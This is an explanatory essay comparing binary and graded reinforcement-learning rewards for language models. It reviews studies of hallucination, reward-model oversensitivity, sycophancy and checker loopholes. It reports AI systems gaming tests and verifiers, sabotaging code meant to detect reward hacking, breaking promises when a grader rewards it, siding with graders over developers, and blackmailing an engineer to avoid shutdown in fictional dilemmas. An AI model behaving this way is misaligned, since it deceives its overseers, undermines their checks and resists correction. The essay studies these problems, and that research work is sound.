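The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary user requests, then tested it on short factual questions with instructions to say "I don't know" when unsure. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28% and right answers from about 49% to 44%. When they made the model answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't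 lost the knowledge. The trained model would still rank lower on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

The binary reward also did better than VeriScore, a graded reward equal to the share of an answer's claims that the documents supported. In longer answers, the share of false claims fell from 62% to 38% with the binary reward and to 41% with VeriScore. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality in which a language model compares answers. The score barely changed with the binary reward (54.7 to 53.9) but fell to 42.2 with VeriScore. A third reward, a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, slightly increased the share of false claims, to 65%.

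These rewards differ in both what they measure and how many values they can take, so Chen and colleagues tested some versions in between. When they converted VeriScore to pass or fail with a 50% threshold, answer quality still dropped. Keeping the contradiction check but asking for a rating from 0 to 10 also gave worse results, because the model learned to write in styles that happened to score well with the checker. The number of levels therefore made some difference, but making the reward binary wasn't enough on its own.

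What counts as a pass matters more. Two binary rewards can have opposite effects on guessing, depending on how they treat "I don't know":

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual binary reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | Always answer |
| Chen and colleagues' binary reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | Answer only when certain |
| Penalty for a 75% threshold | 1 | 0 | −3 | Answer when more than 75% sure |

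The table also shows that a binary reward has to score "I don't know" the same as either a right answer or a wrong one. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns less on average than saying nothing useful. Their model kept answering partly because a KL penalty held it near its original behaviour, and they stopped training if any general skill fell by more than 10%. When they weakened the penalty, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. A third reward value lets the developer set the balance between guessing and not answering without relying on those restraints. Further values help if they reflect something useful, such as the accuracy of the model's confidence.

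### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual quiz called AA-Omniscience. The quiz's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that always guesses scores 100%. In late October, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

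The quiz's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is the penalty for a 50% threshold. The published scores and rates are enough to work out roughly how three of these models would do under other penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if wrong answers cost nothing | Score if they cost 1 | Score if they cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 |
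| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 comes first if there is no penalty for wrong answers and last if the penalty is 3. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the quiz, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

These figures don't show that the type of reward causes the differences, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, training text and much else. Rates can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate on the earlier version of the quiz fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, but that result doesn't show whether OpenAI had changed its rewards, its data or something else.

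## Which signal is easier to cheat?

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Unlike a rewarded lucky guess, which is at least correct, the resulting answer may be wrong or useless.

Graded rewards typically fail by giving small amounts of credit for irrelevant features. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 points for every sentence, even a needless one. A hundred needless sentences then earn 2 points, so answers can keep growing until they hit a length limit. A binary check caps this kind of gain, because padding can't improve on a pass. It typically fails through a loophole, a kind of bad answer that it accepts. The first answer to use the loophole earns as much as a perfect solution, so training reinforces it just as strongly.

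How a model cheats also depends on the source of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models cheat checkers by exploiting explicit rules, but cheat language-model judges through flattery, self-praise and length.

### Equally good answers with different scores

The clearest evidence against fine grading concerns the oversensitivity of reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate it with the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". These are the scores that Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave to seven answers:

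| Answer | Result in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Won the men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Won the women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Won the women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Won the men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | Did not win | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Won the men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | Did not win | −21.9 |

Sock, a wrong answer, outscores Farah, a right one, but the gaps among the right answers are much larger. Strýcová and Hsieh won their title as partners, as did Cabal and Farah, yet the scores differ by 6.5 points within the first pair and 3.9 within the second. Training on these scores would teach a model to name Djokovic, and because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, even a tiny gap can produce a full-size update.

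Standard accuracy tests mostly don't detect the problem, because they always count one answer as better than the others. The best reward models score 94% on RewardBench, a well-known test of this kind.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures instead. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within $\epsilon$ of each other. On the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of only 25%. It fails on the first measure only for the two pairs that compare Farah with a wrong answer.

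Even a reward model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one can be oversensitive. Suppose right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reward model adds a random error between −0.5 and 0.5. Right answers always come out ahead, but one may score 0.6 and another 1.4. A larger tolerance treats more of these pairs as ties, at the cost of missing some real differences:

$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \qquad \text{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

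Here $D$ is discriminative ability. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6 when the tolerance is 2/3. Converting the scores to pass or fail with a cutoff of 0.5 makes both measures 100%.

This argument for binary rewards assumes that the errors are too small to rank a wrong answer above a right one, which isn't true of the Wimbledon scores. It also assumes that the developer knows where to put the cutoff.

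### Turning scores into a few levels

Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the cutoffs from the reward model's uncertainty. They score each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If an answer's score varies a lot between runs, a small lead over another answer means little. They then estimate the probability that the scores of any two answers to a prompt differ by less than a set amount. They put answers in the same group only if that probability is high enough for every pair in the group, and give the groups whole-number rewards in order of their average scores.

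For Skywork V1 the set amount was 10 points. If the repeated runs barely changed the scores, the Wimbledon answers in the table would form two groups, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper group and everyone else in the lower. Clustering can remove true distinctions along with false ones. Sock would no longer score higher than Farah, but Cabal would lose his deserved lead over the two wrong answers. The men's doubles champions would still score lower than the women's.

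The researchers tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 that has several equally good answers per prompt. They also tried a simple binary reward, which passes every answer above the median score. Each cell in the next table lists discriminative ability, then specificity.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Clustered | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% / 42.4% | 97.4% / 52.5% | 67.6% / 60.4% |
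| Skywork V2 | 98.1% / 45.2% | 96.0% / 50.4% | 67.3% / 60.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% / 41.4% | 82.6% / 78.5% | 66.5% / 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% / 35.4% | 85.4% / 56.0% | 65.7% / 58.7% |

The median split reduced each reward model's discriminative ability by roughly 30 points. This makes sense because a median split passes half the answers, however many are good. If two of eight answers are right, two wrong ones also pass. These results support using a few well-placed levels rather than two carelessly placed ones.

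Clustering also lowered scores on the benchmark's stricter measure, which requires every good answer to outscore every bad one. Skywork V1 fell from 99% to 75%, and GRM fell from 83% to 35%.

Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately built an oversensitive reward model to see what a policy would learn from it. In most of the model's training pairs, one answer followed precise instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These spurious preferences made up 10% of the pairs in one version and 20% in another.

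Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions, then worse. In the 20% version, hedging came to dominate their answers. Given a riddle whose answer was a casino, one model added "possibly" to more and more of its sentences during training. With clustered rewards, the model was giving a plain answer by step 64 and gave exactly the same one at step 112. In the 10% version, the raw scores still harmed instruction-following, though less obviously. Limiting the most extreme scores worked well in that version but failed badly in the 20% one.

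A likely reason for the late decline is that, once most attempts follow the instructions, hedging accounts for most of the remaining difference in their scores. A spurious preference that is weak in the training data can therefore still dominate the later stages of training.

The last experiment used the four real reward models. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts with GRPO, using a weak or a strong KL penalty, and tested it on three benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2% before training. Clustered rewards did better than raw scores in 10 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

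| Reward model | Raw, weak penalty | Clustered, weak penalty | Raw, strong penalty | Clustered, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Much of the benefit came from preventing damage. With GRM and a weak penalty, for example, clustering raised the final score by over six points, but the model still ended up slightly worse than before training.

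The claim that clustering was "significantly worse in none" is also weaker than it sounds, because with only three runs per setting, even a large drop can fail to reach significance. With Skywork V2 and a strong penalty, clustering lowered the average by 18 points because in one run the model answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. That one failure produced a standard deviation of 28 points, so the drop didn't count as significant. All the policies also came from one base model and one training algorithm. There is good evidence that oversensitivity does harm, but the evidence that clustering reliably fixes it is more tentative.

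### Yes-or-no verdicts from a learned judge

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a companion chatbot to respond with empathy. One of its reward models picked the preferred answer 98% of the time on a test set. But when a policy was trained on that model's scores, its answers quickly grew to the maximum length. The preferred answers in the reward model's training data were usually the longer ones.

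When the same reward model estimated the probability that an answer was better than a fixed reference answer, the runaway growth came at about 4,000 training samples instead of about 3,000. Converting that probability into a yes or no delayed the growth further.

That last comparison is valuable because the judge stayed the same and only the number of reward values changed. But Zhang and colleagues show the delay only as a curve on a graph, without measuring it. The delay also doesn't remove the problem, because a yes-or-no verdict still rewards length whenever a longer answer is more likely to get a yes.

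Another reward in the same project shows that a binary verdict can be easy to cheat. The policy earned 1 if a judge decided that its reply sounded human and 0 otherwise. When a leading general-purpose model was the judge, the reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange text that fooled the judge. Zhang and colleagues collected these tricks and trained their own judge, which recognized 91% of them. But this judge saw only the reply, so the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring the conversation. A judge that also read the conversation recognized only 31% of the old tricks, but it was the only one that worked for training.

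A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists a policy that is learning to exploit it. Wang and colleagues train reward models on yes-or-no principles extracted from written feedback. These models can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on the same amount of data, but that result measures how well they judge answers and doesn't show whether they would resist exploitation when used to train a policy.

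### Two cases from ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes this change and others together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

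A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and people sometimes like agreement more than accuracy. Each vote is binary, so the trouble didn't come from fine distinctions between good answers. OpenAI doesn't describe how it converted the votes into a reward. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The episode shows that user approval is a risky target, but not how much of the sycophancy came from the votes.

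OpenAI's tests, like the reward, failed to detect sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

A narrower preference caused the second case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, usually in metaphors. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

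OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody intended to reward the words themselves, but they happened to appear in the playful language that the reward was for.

The habit also grew in outputs without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which some rewarded outputs became examples for later training, making the words even more common. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and developed the habit too. This is a good example of a reward making an irrelevant feature more common, though OpenAI doesn't say how many values the reward could take.

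### Loopholes in checkers

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar problem with its learned reward model for helpfulness. The policy learned to produce answers that scored well but weren't what people want, and its performance on complex reasoning got worse. DeepSeek had kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training for this reason. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that DeepSeek introduced preference rewards only in the final stage, after training on rule-based rewards had established the model's reasoning. This limits how long the policy is trained against the reward model, and so its opportunity to learn to exploit it.

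Models can cheat checkers too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles in which a model sees a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find the rule that separates them. The rule might be that trains with a red car go east. The checker tests whether the model's answer classifies the given trains correctly. Some models passed by listing which trains go east instead of looking for a rule.

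To catch this, Helff and colleagues gave the trains new names and checked the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. They tried 1,000 puzzles on each model:

| Model | Answers that passed only with the original names |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
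| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral 3 | 0 |

On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule only 3% of the time, but the original checker would have scored it at about 77%. GPT-5 also wrote some of its lists to look like rules.

Helff and colleagues attribute the cheating to training with verifiable rewards, since none of the models trained without it cheated. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods and the researchers had to assume what they were. The OLMo models are more informative because their training is public. OLMo 3 32B never cheated, while OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, sometimes did.

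The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the original checker and one with the stricter check that renames the trains. In the run with the original checker, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the original checker's reward kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the run with the stricter checker. The runs differed only in what the checker accepted, so closing the loophole prevented the gap without changing how finely the reward was graded.

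Most of the cheating happened on hard puzzles, perhaps because honest solutions to them are rare. Training on a binary reward ideally removes failing answers and keeps passing answers, including cheats, in the same proportions to each other. If a model cheats on 1% of its attempts, cheats end up as about 2% of its answers to a problem it solves honestly half the time, but 91% of its answers to one it solves honestly once in a thousand attempts.

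*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views of how training affects cheating. In one, training tolerates a checker's mistakes, and any cheating comes from the starting model. In the other, training amplifies cheating, which can then spread to the rest of a model's behaviour. Both could be true if the starting model occasionally cheats and training makes those cheats common. The kind of mistake probably matters too. If a checker accepts wrong answers at random, there is no pattern to exploit, but if it always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce it.

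Developers can look for loopholes before training begins by fuzzing the checker, which means running it on many test inputs, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does. Finding loopholes afterwards is harder. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run does not help detect wrong answers that the checker accepted, so someone has to check a sample of the answers independently. In simple decision problems, its method for using these audits reduced cheating and produced more correct answers.

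Another fix is to add a learned judge. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that paired a checker with either a preference reward or a language model that judges whether the answer does what the user wanted. This can catch an answer that follows an instruction literally but misses its purpose. But it makes training more expensive and brings back a judge that the policy can fool.

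### When more training makes answers worse

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a policy trains for a long time against an imperfect reward model. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as scaling laws in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality declines. Researchers call this over-optimization. Later work found a similar decline in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

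Recent experiments with rubrics show that the decline depends heavily on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap but fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models, which was not used in training, checked the judge's decisions.

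Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. The study ran each setup only once, but larger policies trained with the weak judge showed the same growth in false credits.

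Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, and the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it was merely on the right topic.

The study also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the policy learns the rubric's standards. With the weak judge, the likelihood stopped rising around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept going up.

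Even with a strong judge, training made medical answers worse in some ways. When the panel compared answers from before and after training with the rubric in hand, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much less concise, relevant and accurate.

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to leave out. Such a rubric combines the weaknesses of binary and graded signals. Each yes-or-no verdict can have a loophole, and because the verdicts add up, a longer answer has more chances to earn credit.

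Motwani and colleagues found a similar problem in creative writing. When they trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve. They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, while overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then fell.

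Their remedy was to change the target before that decline began. Training started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, and the newest always got half the weight. They also replaced absolute ratings with comparisons, so a story's reward on each criterion was the share of the other attempts it beat. With both changes, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human judges preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

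The next table separates the two changes. The story column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model's stories to the original model's, and the last column shows the gain on HealthBench.

| Training reward | Stories preferred | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute ratings | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| New criteria over time, absolute ratings | 55.7% | 13.4% |
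| New criteria over time, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the benefit came from comparisons for stories and from the changing criteria for medical answers. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably rate medical criteria on an absolute scale, because many of them are close to factual checks, but struggles to rate plot quality that way.

The success of comparisons complicates the case against fine grading. With eight attempts per prompt, a story's reward on one criterion can take eight values, and the judge has to pick a winner even when two stories are equally good. Comparisons are therefore oversensitive by design, yet the policy improved for longer with them than with absolute ratings. Separating equally good answers may do little lasting harm if the judge's choices between them are close to random. The harm in the hedging experiment came from a consistent preference.

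## What wider habits and motives do the rewards leave behind?

A model that earns a reward by cheating might learn one trick for one kind of test, or a general willingness to cheat. Rewards for honest work are ambiguous too, because a score measures only how well an attempt did, not the model's reasons for writing it that way.

### One score, three lessons

Suppose three models attempt the programming exercise from the running example, and each has learned something different from its earlier rewards. One tries to solve the exercise. Another tries to please whatever will grade it, and expects the grader to favor long comments. The third looks for a flaw in the tests and uses it to make them report success. The scores below are made up.

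| What the model has learned to do | Binary reward | Share of tests passed | Share of tests passed, plus a judge's score for readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the exercise | 1 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Please the grader | 1 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Exploit the tests | 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Neither the binary reward nor the share of tests passed can separate the three programs, because all three get the maximum. A judge who reads the code catches the exploit, but also ranks the grader-pleaser above the honest solver. If the grader-pleaser had expected the judge to want plain, correct code, it would have written the same program as the honest solver, and no score, however fine its scale, could distinguish the two.

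So a graded reward helps only if it measures a difference between the answers that the lessons lead to. A binary reward can do that too. For example, a test suite that programs can't tamper with would fail the exploit and pass the other two.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* examines which patterns of thought would be favoured in a similar case, a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training constrains a model's motives even less than its actions. This is consistent with the table, since several motives can produce the same action.

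Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Code that runs without an error, for example, is useful mainly as a step toward code that works. Partial credit for running, as in the scheme that awarded 0.6 for running and printing anything at all, may also train a model to write code that runs even when this brings it no closer to code that works.

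What a reward teaches also depends on the learner. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the model OLMo-2-7B on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pre-training and the other had read 5 billion more tokens, and the two learned different things.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied how far the effects of rewarding a hack can spread. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. One trick is to end the test program early with the code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in production and where these tricks could work.

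The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned a reward. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

In another version of the experiment, researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented the hack as acceptable, such as a statement that the task was only to make the grading scripts pass. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

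The hacks and their rewards were practically the same in both versions, but the extra line changed what the hack meant. Without it, a model that cheats has reason to think its developers don't want it to, and training strengthens its willingness to cheat anyway. With the line, the same cheating counts as following instructions. Pre-training probably matters here, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned that people who cheat in one way often cheat in others.

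The experiment is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and chose tasks where those hacks worked. Later work cited by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models can still generalize badly after inoculation.

### Does the model follow its grader or its users?

A model that does what people want and a model that does what its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these models by making them believe that the grader rewards something other than what people want. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

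*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a reward. A model can seek reward without hacking it, and so behave well for a worrying reason. For example, it might see how to fake a test result but hold back because a grader might notice.

A capable model might not believe a prompt that announced what the grader wanted, or might suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on invented news articles, memos and style guides, about 4,600 documents for each belief. One copy of a model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

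$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want the opposite}) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite},\ \text{users want } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has the feature $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict with users is essential. In early tests that mentioned only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model could adopt the grader's style in order to serve its users.

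The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other three.

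Because coding style is harmless, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and it can finish the job only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the job and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
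|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty accounted for most of the difference. The model can behave honestly, but it did so when it thought honesty would score well, and hardly at all when only its developers were asking. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

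The same method detected models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 after this training, but for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that the Kimi model had also picked up the hacking less strongly.

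This effect may not be general. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the rise during o3's training was smaller and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, which these checkpoints had not. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that verifiable rewards don't always have this effect. The amount and variety of reinforcement learning could matter, as could how much a model has learned about its own training.

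### Why a trait can spread without earning anything

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can spread a trait that the reward doesn't target. A simple version of the argument starts with a trait $z$, which is 1 for attempts that have it and 0 for the rest. Suppose one training step changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage $A$, with step size $\eta$. The share of attempts with the trait then changes by

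$$\Delta \bar z = \eta \times \text{average of } (A \times z) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(A, z)$$

The second equality holds because the advantages in a group average zero. A trait spreads if the attempts that have it tend to score above average, whether or not the trait raised their scores. Biologists know this rule as the Price equation, with the number of offspring in place of the advantage. In a real language model, making one answer more likely also changes the probability of others, so the rule could fail. Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the rule on models trained with GRPO and found that it closely tracked how traits changed.

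The rule also shows how the choice between binary and graded rewards can affect side effects. Suppose that in the running example only programs C and D, which passed 21 and 15 of the 25 tests, hide errors by returning a default value. Under the binary reward, both programs fail, the covariance is −0.14, and hiding errors becomes rarer. When the reward is the share of tests passed, both score above average, the covariance is +0.14, and hiding errors spreads about as fast as it declined under the binary reward. Binary rewards aren't safer in general, because a bad habit found only in A and B, which passed every test, would spread under both rewards, and faster under the binary one (a covariance of 0.43 against 0.32).

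This is arithmetic, not an experiment. None of the studies of broader misbehaviour or reward-seeking described above held the task fixed and changed only whether the reward was binary or graded, so they can't show which kind leaves better motives behind. The closest is *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), which trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. It tried a score for how concerning the findings were, then a binary reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditors hacked both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions they hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations held up better. But the models being investigated changed along with the reward, and the study covers hacking of the audit, not what else the auditor might do afterwards.

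If a reward-seeker and an honest model always receive the same reward, the covariance for reward-seeking is zero and the reward favours neither. Something else must then favour one over the other, possibly the variety of the training tasks. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

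Training on many tasks can favor reward-seeking over task-specific skills, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a skill that works on only one task starts with a weight of 0.01, and reward-seeking starts with a weight of 0.000001. A strategy's weight doubles after every ten rounds in which it earns the reward. After 200 rounds on a single task, both have doubled 20 times, and the skill still has 10,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. If the 200 rounds are split evenly across ten tasks, each task's skill gets only 20 rounds and doubles twice, to 0.04. Reward-seeking works on all ten tasks, so it still doubles 20 times and reaches about 1, well above any single skill.

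An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same conclusion. In it, reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still prevail if the training was varied enough.

Varying the training situations normally helps correct bad lessons. In one well-known experiment, a program earned a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around during training would distinguish those two habits, because running right would no longer reliably earn the reward. It wouldn't distinguish looking for the coin from seeking the reward itself, because a reward-seeking program would work out that the coin earns the reward wherever it is.

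The prediction leaves out other habits that increase reward across many tasks, such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's work, neither of which involves thinking about a grader. Variety should favour these habits for the same reason. Which general strategy prevails then depends on how common each was at the start and how often the graders make mistakes that only a reward-seeker would exploit.

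### Teaching the reasons

Another way to narrow what a model learns is to include the reasons in the training text. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later work on the problem.

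*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies on older Claude models. The obvious remedy, training on cases like the test in which the model behaves well, improved test scores but not results on separate audits of the model's behaviour. In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on it still cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

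*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses without any ethical reasoning reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the responses included the reasoning, it fell to 3%. The advice dataset contained 3 million tokens and worked as well as 85 million tokens of text that imitated the test.

A model trained on responses that simply decline to blackmail someone could learn any of several lessons, such as "don't blackmail", "don't do it in stories like this one" or "behave well when this looks like a test". Responses that also include the reasoning are consistent with far fewer lessons. A reward for declining, whether binary or graded, would have the same weakness as responses without reasoning, because it would depend only on the choice, not on the reason for it. Some of the benefit of including reasoning may have come from the extra text itself, since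 longer responses give the model more to learn from.

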